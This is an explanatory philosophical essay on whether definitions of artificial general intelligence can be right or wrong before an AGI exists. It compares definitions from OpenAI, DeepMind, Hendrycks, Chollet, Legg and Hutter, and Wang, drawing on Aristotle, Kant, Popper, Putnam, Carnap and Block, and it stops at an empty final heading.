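# Can a definition of artificial general intelligence be correct or incorrect before any such system exists?

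## What AGI has been taken to mean, and the kinds of definition

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, a machine with abilities as broad as a human's. Most AI systems of the twentieth century did one thing, such as play chess or read handwriting, and researchers came to use "AGI" for the goal of building a machine that could take on almost any task. Several of the biggest AI companies now say this is their goal. But people disagree about what the term means more precisely. Some mean a machine that can do most paid work. Others mean one that learns new things as readily as a person does, whatever it can already do, and those could be quite different machines. For most of the term's history, there was no accepted example of AGI to check a definition against.

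Suppose two people agree about which jobs an AI system does well, where it fails, how much data it was trained on, and how fast it learns something new, but only one of them thinks it is AGI. More testing won't settle the question, since they would agree about those results too. One of them may be misusing a word, like someone who calls a tenant a landlord. Or one may have a mistaken idea of what general intelligence is, as people once had mistaken ideas of what gold is. Or neither may be wrong and they may be using "AGI" to mean different things, in which case it isn't obvious that they disagree.

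In September 2026, Musser asked researchers about large language models, the systems trained to predict the next word of a text, for *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, thinks AGI came with language. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig had already declared in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived, because the models of the time could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Joscha Bach, of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness, thinks today's machines don't qualify, because a truly intelligent system should not have to take in the whole internet first. The two may well differ over some facts, but they could agree that the models do things outside their training and that they are trained on an enormous amount of text, and still disagree about whether the models are AGI.

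### Where the term came from

The physicist Mark Gubrud used the phrase "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article on future military technology and its dangers, but hardly anyone noticed. He meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, can reason with general knowledge, and could be used in place of human intelligence in practically any industrial or military operation.

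The term was coined a second time around 2002, when the AI researcher Ben Goertzel was editing a book with Cassio Pennachin on approaches to broadly capable AI. Their working title, "Real AI", seemed too provocative, and Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?* that he emailed friends for something better. Shane Legg, who had once worked for him and later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". Goertzel didn't love it, but he liked the alternatives less. Pei Wang, another AI researcher, took part in the same discussion, according to Huxiu's *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026). The group learned only some years later that Gubrud had used the term before them.

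The early proponents of the term "AGI" wanted a name to rally researchers around. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, in Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, describes the term as a reaction to projects like Deep Blue, IBM's chess machine, which had persuaded some researchers that their field was losing sight of its original aim. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a put-down of everybody whose research was merely "narrow". On both accounts, the term marked off a research programme, which could do without a criterion for success while nobody was close to succeeding. Goertzel himself had doubts about the words "general" and "intelligence". He wrote that no real system will ever be totally general, and that nobody has a totally clear idea of what "intelligence" means.

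The meaning has changed since then. Early descriptions of a generally intelligent machine included physical abilities. In 1970 the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky predicted machines that would read Shakespeare and grease a car, and a later test, usually credited to Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, requires a machine to enter a stranger's house and make coffee. Robots continued to struggle with tasks such as opening doors and doing laundry, and Mitchell says that common definitions then dropped the physical requirement. AGI came to mean mastery of cognitive tasks, and later whatever a person can do at a computer with an internet connection. The expected level of ability also rose. Agüera y Arcas complained to Musser that many people who now say "AGI" mean superintelligence, a machine far beyond any human. He treats generality and level of ability as separate dimensions. A pocket calculator, for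 example, is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

The economic reading of AGI is as old as the phrase. Gubrud's 1997 wording already included usefulness in industry as one of its conditions, so the popular account that business leaders turned a scientific term into an economic one is only partly right.

### Six definitions

Six definitions mark out most of the ground now in dispute. Three of them are definitions of AGI.

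OpenAI's Charter, published in 2018, uses "AGI" for "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition judges a system by the work it does and requires it to do better than people, while other definitions require only that it match them. OpenAI has also used a looser wording, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", in *Our vision for the future of AGI*.

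In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind replaced a single threshold with a grid that classifies systems by breadth and performance. Breadth is either narrow or general. Performance runs from "Emerging" (about as good as an unskilled human, or somewhat better) through "Competent" (at least as good as the median skilled adult) up to "Superhuman". They graded ChatGPT as an emerging AGI, but a person can accept the scheme and still question whether an emerging AGI counts as AGI.

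*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the standard for AGI as "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". It divides cognition into ten areas, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, following a theory that psychologists developed from a century of intelligence testing. It deliberately excludes physical skills. Each area counts for 10 per cent of the score, and a system that scores 100 per cent is an AGI. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

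The other three are definitions of intelligence. François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines it as efficiency in acquiring skills: how much new ability a system gains over a range of tasks, given what it started with and how much experience it needed. A system that plays superbly after a billion practice games may be very skilled and, in Chollet's sense, not very intelligent. Legg and Marcus Hutter, in *Universal Intelligence* (2007), define it as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They also give a formula,

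Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where V is the total reward that the agent π can expect in the environment μ, K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, and the sum runs over every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Because of the factor 2^(−K), simple environments weigh most. Wang, in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to one's environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources.

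None of those three is a definition of AGI, because none has a threshold. Legg and Hutter's formula gives every agent a number but doesn't set one at which AGI begins. Chollet's efficiency is also a matter of degree. Wang's definition doesn't require any particular level of skill, so a system that adapts well and knows very little could count as intelligent. Anyone using them to decide whether a machine is AGI has to add a cut-off, and probably also a comparison class, meaning the people or standard to judge the machine against. Legg co-wrote two of the six, the 2007 formula and the 2023 grid, and they don't measure the same thing, which makes any appeal to the inventor of the term a little awkward.

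The same two people might consider a more definite system, one that does nearly every kind of office work better than the people who do it for a living. It needed an immense amount of training data, and it retains nothing from one session to the next. They could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether the system is AGI, because they could be using different definitions. If office work makes up most economically valuable work, the system is AGI under OpenAI's Charter. It is not AGI under the definition given by Hendrycks and colleagues, because it scores zero on long-term memory storage, one of their ten areas, and so cannot total more than 90 per cent. (They discuss almost exactly this case, and call the condition a form of amnesia.) The huge training set counts against it on Chollet's measure. It probably fails Wang's definition too, since a system that keeps nothing it learns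 is hardly adapting. Legg and Hutter's formula gives it a number but doesn't settle whether it is AGI.

### Kinds of definition

Knowing what kind of definition each of the six is helps in judging which is right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Definitions* (2008) opens with people who want different things from a definition. A commission defining the border between two countries wants precision. A chemist looking for the definition of gold wants accuracy. A mathematician who decides what "group" will mean wants fecundity, a definition from which a lot of mathematics follows, and it is no objection that the word means something else outside mathematics.

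In the seventeenth century, John Locke also used gold to illustrate the difference between nominal and real definitions. A nominal definition gives the meaning of a word. For Locke, the word "gold" stood for the idea of a body that is yellow, heavy, malleable and fusible. A real definition describes what the thing is, in this case the hidden constitution that makes gold yellow and heavy. People used the word for thousands of years without knowing that constitution. Finding a real definition requires studying the thing itself, rather than how people use the word, which is how we find a nominal one.

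The difficulty with AGI is that, if none exists, there is nothing to examine. Hendrycks and colleagues examine people instead, whom they call the only existing example of general intelligence. That is sensible if general intelligence in a machine would be the same sort of thing as general intelligence in a person. But the psychologist Alison Gopnik told Scientific American that there is no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural. If she is right, the approach is much less sensible, because there is nothing for a real definition of general intelligence to describe correctly.

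A stipulative definition assigns a meaning to a word, whether or not the word was used that way before. The encyclopedia's example is an invented word, "raimex". If you stipulate that a raimex is a rational, imaginative, experiencing being, then every raimex is rational by definition. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's Charter is worded as a stipulation, since it follows the words "by which we mean". If it is read that way, it can't be false, though it can be vague, self-serving, or a bad guide for a company.

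Critics don't always read OpenAI's definition as a stipulation. Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence. Her question wouldn't challenge a pure stipulation, because OpenAI could reply that it was only explaining its own vocabulary. But if OpenAI uses "AGI" only as its Charter defines it, then an announcement of AGI means just that a product meets the company's description of AGI. It doesn't imply that the product has other qualities people associate with general intelligence, such as understanding or learning like a human.

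One kind of stipulation leaves more room for error. Saul Kripke pointed out that one can introduce the name "Jack the Ripper" for whoever committed certain murders, and that the description then fixes whom the name refers to without giving the name's meaning. The same man could have died in infancy and murdered nobody. One can introduce general terms in the same way. Someone might stipulate that "general intelligence" refers to whatever in people lets them learn so many different trades, and still be quite wrong about what that is.

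A descriptive definition also gives a meaning, but it has to fit how people already use the term. If a philosopher's definition of "know" or "free" fits existing usage poorly, that counts as an objection to it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three grades of fit.

The least demanding grade is extensional adequacy, which requires that no actual thing be a counterexample to the definition. A definition of George Washington as the first US president reaches only this grade, because the description picks out the right man but someone else could have been first. Intensional adequacy requires that no possible thing be a counterexample. "Water is H2O" meets this requirement if Kripke and Hilary Putnam were right that a word like "water" refers to the same substance in every possible situation, since nothing could then be water without being H2O. The third grade, sense adequacy,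 requires the definition to give the term its right sense. "Water is H2O" fails here because people understood the word "water" before anyone had heard of hydrogen. The old definition "man is a laughing animal" fails all three.

The lowest grade, extensional adequacy, is strangely easy for a definition of AGI to reach. A term's extension is everything it actually applies to. If the extension of "AGI" is empty, any definition that no existing machine meets is extensionally adequate. "A machine that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work" passes, if no machine yet does, and so does "a computer that has been to Pluto and back". Existing machines can still rule out a definition that is too broad. If AGI were any machine that beats every human at arithmetic, pocket calculators would be AGI, and nobody thinks they are. But one can't use actual cases to choose among the remaining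 definitions. That requires arguing from possible cases, about what one would call a machine that nobody has built.

OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered defining AGI as an AI that can generate $100 billion in profit. Hendrycks and colleagues object that narrow technologies such as the iPhone can also earn billions. The iPhone isn't an AI, so it is not a counterexample to the definition, but it is easy to imagine a narrow AI product that sells as well and would be one. The objection therefore challenges the definition's intensional adequacy. It is a good objection if the definition was descriptive, but irrelevant if the two companies only wanted a number for a contract.

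The last kind is explication, Rudolf Carnap's word for replacing a vague concept with a more exact one that keeps its central uses. An explication keeps some of what people mean by a term and stipulates the rest. The philosopher Alan Ross Anderson called the result a "good thing to mean" by the word. The encyclopedia's example is the set-theoretic definition of the ordered pair ⟨x, y⟩ as the set {{x}, {x, y}}. Mathematicians need two ordered pairs to be identical exactly when their first members are identical and their second members are too, and the definition meets that need. It also makes x a member of a member of the pair, which is not part of the ordinary idea of an ordered pair, but mathematicians accept this because it doesn't interfere with what the concept is for.

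Hendrycks and colleagues are probably offering an explication. They start from an informal idea, want to make it concrete, and admit that their equal weights are one of many possible configurations. So it matters little that ordinary speakers have never heard of the ten areas. A serious objection would be that a machine could score 100 per cent and still lack what people wanted the concept of AGI to pick out. The *Levels of AGI* grid looks like the same kind of proposal.

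The kinds overlap, and a definition can change from one kind to another. OpenAI's definition may have begun as a stipulation in a company document, but journalists and critics have since quoted it so often that it is now part of how people use "AGI", and a descriptive definition has to account for that use. Much of the argument over AGI seems to consist of judging a definition of one kind by the standard of another. People cite facts about usage against someone who was stipulating a meaning, or offer a stipulation to someone who was asking what general intelligence is.

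### Whether an example exists yet

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying, "Welcome to the AGI era." Brockman personally believes that OpenAI has reached AGI, but he left it to users to decide whether Astra qualifies (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Three days later Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, whose chips OpenAI used to train the model, wrote that AGI had arrived. It was his second such declaration of the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs*). Others denied it, partly on the evidence from tests. Toby Walsh, of the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities.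 Johnson did not believe the claim because there is no definition stable enough to judge it by, but without a stable definition nobody can show that Astra falls short either. Hu Zhe, the writer of the Huxiu essay, took the dispute itself as a sign that AGI has not come, because the arguing would have stopped if a machine had really crossed the line. But people were using different definitions, so they could still disagree after a machine had met one of them. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig thought a machine had met theirs by 2023, so some people in the field would reject even the statement that AGI had no examples before Astra.

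## The view that a definition of AGI is a decision, neither correct nor incorrect

If people agree about everything a machine can do but disagree about whether it is AGI, there may be no fact left for them to disagree about. On this view, to define AGI is to decide what to call AGI. The decision may be wise or foolish, but it can't be correct or incorrect, because it doesn't describe anything.

### Defining what does not exist

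The oldest argument for the view comes from Greek logic. Applied to AGI, it runs:

1. To define a thing correctly is to state what it is.
2. What does not exist has no nature for anyone to know.
3. No AGI exists.
4. Therefore nobody can define AGI correctly.

The second premise comes from Aristotle's *Posterior Analytics*, a treatise on scientific knowledge. His example is the goat-stag, an imaginary animal, part goat and part deer. You may know what the name signifies, "but it is impossible to know what a goatstag is" (translation given in Cohen, 2008, *Aristotle on Definition*). Stags shed their antlers every year and goats keep their horns. Two people could argue about which of these a goat-stag does, but they would have no animal to look at, so whatever they settled on would be a decision. An argument about whether an AGI must have a body looks similar if there is no AGI to examine. It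 also seems to follow that nobody can define AGI incorrectly, since there is no nature to misdescribe.

But Aristotle's premise is about knowledge, so it doesn't show that an early definition can't be correct. Suppose somebody builds an AGI in 2040, researchers work out what makes it generally intelligent, and a definition from 2007 turns out to describe it well. Nobody could have known that in 2007, but it would be natural to say that the definition had been right all along. Ruling this out would require the much stronger claim that there is no fact about what a future thing will be until it exists.

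The third premise is disputed, and it is harder to establish than it looks because nobody can tell whether AGI exists without some idea of what would count as AGI. Whether the premise is true can therefore depend on what someone means by "AGI". Aristotle would probably reply that every inquiry begins with the meaning of a name, and that we ask what a thing is only once we know that it exists, but in this case people already disagree about what the name means.

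Aristotle was uneasy about definitions that only explain names. He pointed out that if a definition did nothing more, any string of words, even the *Iliad*, would be a definition, because we could always invent a name for it. He later accepted that explaining a name is one kind of definition, but he distinguished two ways a string of words can be one thing. The *Iliad* is one only because its parts are joined together, while other statements are one because they attribute a single thing to a single subject.

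That distinction raises a question about the definition from Hendrycks and colleagues, which adds up scores in ten areas. Do the ten areas belong together in a machine, or do they only share a name? Psychologists had reasons for grouping them in people, but those reasons might not hold for a system built very differently.

Aristotle's other kind of definition gives a thing's cause. He defined thunder as the noise of fire being quenched in the clouds. He was wrong, since thunder is the sound of air suddenly heated by lightning, and people could discover this because there was thunder to study. According to the goat-stag argument, no one can correct a definition of AGI in this way until an AGI exists.

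### The declaration of a project

Kant discussed a case closer to that of somebody who defines a machine in order to build it. In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), he held that nobody can strictly define gold or water. One person's idea of gold includes its resistance to rust while another person has never heard of that, and new observations keep adding some properties and removing others. We study water by experiment rather than relying on what we mean by the word.

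By contrast, I can always define a concept that I have invented, because I must know what I meant by it. But the definition doesn't show that such an object exists, or even that it could. Kant's example is a ship's clock, which keeps time at sea and which clockmakers had built by then. He can't tell from the concept alone whether such a clock is possible, so he would rather call his explanation "a declaration of my project" than the definition of an object.

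Kant made an exception for mathematics, where the definition comes with a way to produce the thing defined. *Definitions of Kant's categories* (Nunez, 2014) explains this using the circle. If you know that a circle is a line whose points are all equally far from a centre, you know that you can draw one by moving around a point at a constant distance. No definition of AGI comes with a comparable method. Legg and Hutter's formula is about as exact as a definition in geometry, but nobody can build a highly intelligent agent just by reading it.

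Kant's phrase fits OpenAI's Charter well. In 2018 the company declared what it meant to build, and that declaration didn't establish that anyone could build it. No study of machines could have shown that this wasn't OpenAI's project. But a later claim that the project is finished can be wrong. If OpenAI reworded the Charter so that Astra met it, the company would have changed its project without discovering anything about AGI.

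Kant was thinking of a single inventor who knows what he has in mind, but OpenAI has published at least two wordings of its definition of AGI. One describes systems "generally smarter than humans", and another describes systems that can do most economically valuable work. A machine could meet the first and not the second if much of that work needed hands, so the company may have had more than one project under the same name.

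Kant's description also fits some of the other definitions badly. Chollet and Wang define intelligence, a concept people had long before anyone planned an intelligent machine. People got it largely from one another's behaviour, so it is more like the concept of gold than that of a ship's clock. "AGI" seems to be an invented goal that includes this older concept. For concepts that philosophers inherit, Kant advised working with incomplete definitions, which he thought could be very useful, and leaving the full definition until the end of the inquiry. AGI research has proceeded in roughly this way since 2002, though perhaps not by design.

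### Definitions as shorthand

Karl Popper thought that science could do without the search for correct definitions. He attacked it in chapter 11 of *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). *Open Society condensed Chapter 11 Essentialism* (2006) reproduces much of that chapter. Aristotle would read "A puppy is a young dog" from left to right, as an answer to "What is a puppy?" Popper read scientific definitions from right to left, as answers to questions like "What shall we call a young dog?" The word "puppy" is shorthand, and nobody learns anything about dogs from adopting it. Nor can we make our language precise by defining everything, because each definition uses further words that would need definitions too.

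In Popper's view, scientists cope with vague words by not relying on their exact meaning. Geologists use the word "sand-dune" without knowing exactly how high a heap of sand must be to count as one. When they need more precision, they write "dunes between 4 and 30 feet high". Somebody who followed this advice would report GPT-5's scores in the ten areas that Hendrycks and colleagues test, rather than ask whether it was AGI, and let readers call the system whatever they liked.

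This is good advice for writing up an experiment, but it helps less with a contract like the one OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered. Such a contract makes something happen when AGI arrives, so the parties have to rely on the word.

One of Popper's examples also shows that a term can carry a mistaken assumption. Physicists assumed that whether two distant events happen at the same time doesn't depend on the observer, until Einstein found that it does. Popper insisted that Einstein was correcting a theory, not analysing the meaning of "simultaneous", and that seems right. But the false theory had gone unnoticed because it was part of how physicists understood an ordinary-looking word. If Gopnik is right that there is no such thing as general intelligence, "AGI" could carry a similar mistake. Popper could answer that we should then state the false theory openly and refute it. Even so,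 people who define AGI would sometimes be committing themselves to something false, whereas people who merely introduce an abbreviation never do.

Popper may also have been unfair to Aristotle, whom he accused of relying on an unerring intuition of essences. *Did Popper and Quine invent "Aristotelian essentialism"?* (2012) argues that the doctrine comes more from careless twentieth-century reading than from anything Aristotle wrote. His definition of thunder looks like a causal hypothesis, which carries information that defining "puppy" as "young dog" does not.

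### Putnam's robots

The most detailed modern argument for the view is about consciousness. Putnam (1964) argued in *Robots* that the question of whether robots are conscious "calls for a decision and not for a discovery".

He imagined a robot called Oscar that has the same psychology as a human being. This requires more than behaving like one. The simplest explanations of Oscar's behavior and of human behavior must involve the same psychological states, related in the same ways. Only the physical parts differ. When Oscar looks at a rose, some internal state plays the role that the sensation of red plays in us. Is Oscar conscious?

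Putnam rejected the arguments on both sides. Some people think that a robot only plays back its programmer's wit, as a gramophone plays music, but that isn't true of a robot that learns and comes up with new jokes. Others think that Oscar can't be conscious because it is an artefact whose designers planned its behaviour. But we might discover that the same is true of us, and we wouldn't conclude that we had never been conscious. On the other side, materialists argue that sensations are brain processes. Even if they are right, this doesn't show that Oscar is conscious, because Oscar may not have brain processes.

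That leaves the position that Oscar either is or isn't conscious and that we can never know which. Putnam replies by supposing that robots like Oscar build robots of their own, which he writes as ROBOTS, and regard them as mere machines. A robot philosopher wonders whether ROBOTS are conscious. It knows how they are built and has a full account of their psychology, but it can imagine them with sensations as easily as without, so it concludes that there is a further fact it will never know.

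As outside observers, we see no reason to believe in this further fact. The robot philosopher can already answer every reasonable question about the ROBOTS. It goes wrong because its question is grammatical and it can picture both answers. According to Putnam, we are in exactly the same position with respect to robots, so we have no better reason to believe in a hidden fact about Oscar.

Putnam argued that we have to decide whether to treat robots as fellow members of our linguistic community. If we accept them, we can find out whether a particular robot is conscious as we do with each other, but if we reject them, nothing will count as a robot's being conscious. Until we decide, he held, the statement that robots like Oscar are conscious has no truth value.

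He thought some decisions were better than others. He preferred to count such robots as conscious, because discriminating by the hardness or softness of a body's parts seemed to him as silly as discriminating by skin colour. The commentator at the same symposium found him "too ready to give robots the vote", and suggested that in an actual case we might accept such a robot "helplessly". If so, "decision" may be the wrong word, since people might find themselves talking to and about robots as they do to and about each other, without having decided to.

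The argument needs changes before it applies to intelligence. Oscar shares our psychology, so it learns and reasons as we do, and hardly anyone who accepted this would still ask whether it was as intelligent as a person. People argue about AGI because actual machines are so unlike us. They are better than experts at some things and fail at others that most people find easy. So instead of supposing that a machine shares our psychology, we have to suppose that everyone agrees about what it can do, how it learns and how it works inside.

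If machines knew all this about the machines they had built, they could still disagree about whether those machines had "general intelligence". If they disagreed about whether the standard should be the median adult or the best expert, it is hard to believe they would be missing a fact. Putnam's argument seems to work well for that sort of dispute.

This view works less well for disputes about machines that nobody fully understands. Putnam could describe his robot philosopher completely because he invented it, but nobody has a complete description of Astra. Two people who disagree about whether Astra is AGI may really be disagreeing about whether it solves many different problems in one way or in hundreds of unrelated ways, and they could discover which is true.

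The decision about AGI also differs from the one Putnam describes. In his story, one community decides whether to accept the robots, and the question has no answer until it decides. With AGI, several groups have already made different decisions, so "Astra is AGI" has a truth value under each definition that is precise enough to apply.

### How a stipulation can fail

Even if a definition of AGI is only a stipulation, its author can get several things wrong, and people can discover most of these mistakes before anyone builds an AGI.

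A definition of AGI may contradict itself. A committee trying to satisfy all its members might define AGI as a system that acts without human instruction and acts only when a person instructs it. No system could meet that definition, and we can know this without examining any machines.

A definition can also be free of contradiction and still be impossible to satisfy. Nunez notes that Kant thought this of a plane figure with two straight sides, since the idea isn't contradictory but nobody can construct the figure in space. Similarly, somebody might define AGI as a computer program that can answer every well-posed mathematical question. Nothing can meet this definition, although it sounds coherent, because Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can work out, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. The definition isn't false if it is only a stipulation, but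 it is a mistake as the declaration of a project.

A more common fault is that a definition is too incomplete to apply. OpenAI's Charter requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work", but doesn't specify how to measure "most". Machines that outperform people in jobs accounting for 60 per cent of all wages but only 40 per cent of hours worked would pass by one measure and fail by the other. The Charter also doesn't specify whether "humans" means average workers or the best ones. The value of work also changes. If machines do a job very cheaply, people will stop paying much for it, so a system could reduce the value of the work that was supposed to make it AGI.

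Pointing at Astra and declaring that "AGI" means that sort of thing does not avoid these difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Wittgenstein, notes that definitions by pointing only look simple, because they work only if the listener already has a good deal of language and many concepts. Someone who sees you point at Astra still has to know whether you mean things that write software, things that learned from text, or some other sort.

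A stipulation can't create facts. Defining AGI as the machine that will cure cancer doesn't mean that any machine will. Aristotle made the general point that a definition doesn't guarantee that the thing defined can exist.

People have the most freedom to stipulate a term's meaning when the term is new. Gubrud could use "artificial general intelligence" more or less as he liked in 1997, though "intelligence" already had an established meaning. A company that redefines "AGI" now is changing a term that many people already use, and they will continue to understand it in its old senses.

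There is also reason to doubt the premise that what does not exist has no nature to know, at least for things that people make. Later in the same work, Aristotle says that a house exists to preserve one's goods, and he counts such purposes among the causes through which we understand a thing. Someone who knew what a house was for, and how well it had to keep out rain and thieves, would know a good deal about what a house is, and could have known it before any houses existed.

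Engineers write specifications in this way. A specification for a pump gives the required flow and pressure, whether or not such a pump exists. The specification can still be wrong if a pump that meets it can't do the job it was meant for, such as draining a mine. A definition of AGI could be correct or incorrect in the same way if AGI were meant for one job. The Charter comes close to naming one. But people want AGI for many different things, and some researchers want to understand intelligence and have no particular job in mind, so they share no purpose against which to check their definitions.

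The view is still right about part of any definition that sets a threshold for AGI. No study of people or machines will show that ten areas should count equally, or that the standard should be a well-educated adult rather than the median one, so somebody has to decide. But the need to decide has little to do with whether AGI exists. If Huang is right that AGI has arrived, somebody will still have to choose the weights and the standard. If he is wrong, the lack of an example doesn't turn the rest of the definition into a decision, because people can still ask whether anything could satisfy it and whether the general intelligence it refers to is something that people really have.

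## The view that a definition is correct if it fits how the word is used

"AGI" may have begun as a stipulation, but many people now use the word, and a claim about what they mean by it can be false. A dictionary that defined "widow" as a woman whose sister has died would be wrong because English speakers don't use the word that way. On this view, someone who thinks "AGI" means a machine that beats everyone at chess is wrong for the same reason, and others can correct the mistake before any AGI exists.

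### Reporting, stipulating and advocating

The philosopher Robert Ennis, in *Definition*, distinguishes three things that people do with definitions. They report what a word means, stipulate what it will mean, or advocate a meaning that takes a side on some issue. People can do all three with the same sentence, such as "AGI is a machine that does most paid work better than people". A journalist who uses it to explain the term to readers is reporting, lawyers who write it into a contract are stipulating, and a campaigner who uses it because he thinks the term ought to draw attention to jobs is advocating. David Hitchcock (2021), in a book also called *Definition*, adopts the same three acts in a practical guide to making and judging definitions.

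A definition that reports how a word is used is true or false, but one that stipulates a meaning is neither, because it works like an instruction. Ennis thinks a stipulation still fails if the person giving it has no right to. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union defined "planet" so that a planet must have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit, which ruled out Pluto. Phil Metzger, a former NASA scientist, replied that planetary scientists had never stopped calling bodies like Pluto planets. Ennis argues that if the union had no authority over the word, it was really reporting and advocating a meaning, and it owed people evidence and arguments.

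Someone who advocates a definition can also be wrong, because the position behind it may be unjustified. Ennis imagines a school superintendent who defines a segregated school as one where more than 80 per cent of the pupils belong to a given minority race. The superintendent takes a position on which schools break the law and has to defend it.

Some of the current argument over AGI is about how the term has been used, which people can check. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus argue in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that recent claims to have reached AGI depend on redefining it. They say the term originally meant flexible competence across a wide range of environments, that this meaning stayed broadly stable for years, and that economic definitions came later. Part of this looks wrong, because Gubrud's 1997 definition already mentioned industrial use, and Legg and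 Hutter, whom they cite for the older meaning, were defining intelligence, not AGI. The paper may still be right that the researchers who took up the term in the 2000s cared most about flexibility, which one could check by reading what those researchers wrote.

### Why existing machines cannot decide

If there are no AGIs, comparing a definition of "AGI" with the things people apply the term to is not an adequate test, because every definition that nothing satisfies will pass. Even "a round square" is extensionally adequate. So are "a robot that can do every human job" and "a machine with no body that can do every human job", as long as nobody has built either, although no machine could be both.

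If Brockman and Huang are right that AGI has arrived, at least one AGI exists, and the definition "a round square" fails because it applies to nothing. But one example doesn't help much. If GPT-6 Astra is the only AGI, then "a model called GPT-6 Astra" is extensionally adequate, though nobody thinks the term means that.

*Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap, 1955) discusses words that, like this one, apply to nothing that exists. The German words *Einhorn* and *Kobold* mean "unicorn" and "goblin". Since there are no unicorns or goblins, a dictionary that swapped the translations would fit the actual world just as well. W. V. O. Quine had argued that when several meanings fit the same things, there is "nothing for the lexicographer to be right or wrong about". Carnap doubted that anyone who had learned both languages by using them would accept the swapped dictionary.

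Carnap's solution was to ask speakers about possible cases. Suppose one linguist translates *Pferd* as "horse" and another as "horse or unicorn". They can't use actual animals to settle which translation is right, but they can describe to Karl, a German speaker, an animal like a horse with one horn in the middle of its forehead, and ask whether he would call it a *Pferd*. His answer is evidence for one translation and against the other. Karl doesn't have to believe that such animals exist, and Carnap allowed even cases that the laws of nature rule out.

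To test a definition of AGI, we can describe a machine that has no body and does any office job as well as a professional, and ask people whether they would call it AGI. If nearly all of them say yes, a definition that requires a body is wrong about what they mean. Defining AGI as a round square is also wrong if people agree to call at least one describable machine an AGI, since no machine could be a round square.

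Carnap also saw that the answers would sometimes be unclear. Karl has never had to decide whether *Mensch* (human being) applies to a creature halfway between a man and a hawk, and so in a sense he "does not completely understand his own word". This hardly bothers him, because he never meets such creatures. People who talked about AGI in 2005 were in much the same position with today's models. Few of them had thought about a machine that outdoes experts at some tasks and fails at others that most people find easy, and they had no need to decide whether it would count as AGI.

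### Block's lookup machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block used a machine that could exist but didn't to attack a definition of intelligence. People had drawn the definition from the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in a typed conversation. Under this definition, a system is intelligent if its conversation is good enough, whatever is going on inside.

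Before attacking the view, Block improved it. He removed the human judges, because they are easy to fool. In the 1960s, Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about two hundred lines that imitated a psychiatrist, mostly by picking out words like "father" and turning them into questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block also allowed for people who could talk sensibly but don't, because they are paralysed or have a reason to act stupid. In his improved version, intelligence is the capacity to give sensible replies to whatever anyone might say.

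Block then described the machine. A person can type only so many sentences in an hour, and English has only so many words, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is enormous but finite. Block imagined a very large, clever and well-funded team listing every one of these conversations in which at least one party makes sense. To make the replies convincing, the programmers might write what his Aunt Bertha would say. They would then record the whole list on tape.

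Someone now types a sentence, A. The machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and types its second sentence, B. The person types C. The machine finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, picks one and types its fourth sentence. It continues like this for an hour. A longer conversation requires a longer tape. In another version, the programmers store a branching tree with one good reply to each possible opening, one to each possible answer to that reply, and so on.

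This machine can reply sensibly to anything, so it is intelligent by the definition. But it only searches a list. If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun and put it there. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that the definition is therefore wrong.

Nobody has built the machine, and Block had no correct definition of intelligence to replace the one he rejected, but he thought he needed neither. If somebody's definition of "life" implied that paper clips were alive, we could reject it without being able to say what life is.

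Block considered the objection that he had given "intelligent" a new meaning by adding a condition about what happens inside. He answered with a story in which Jones plays chess against two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly. Then you learn that he has been copying each grandmaster's moves into the other game. You stop thinking of his play as evidence of genius, but you haven't changed what you mean by "intelligent", because the word already worked that way. Block also doesn't require an intelligent system to work as we do. He would count Martians who talked and acted like us as intelligent even if their minds worked quite differently, so long as they weren't searching a tape.

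In February 2026 four researchers at the University of California San Diego defined AGI as a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argued in *Nature* that it is already here. In the comments under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objected that a large enough lookup table could do any such task that goes through a keyboard, and nobody would call it intelligent. Block had argued that a lookup table could control a robot too, because an intelligent being could have senses that deliver only a finite number of different inputs in a given time. The lookup table is therefore a problem for any definition of AGI based only on what a system can do.

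### Five cases and four definitions

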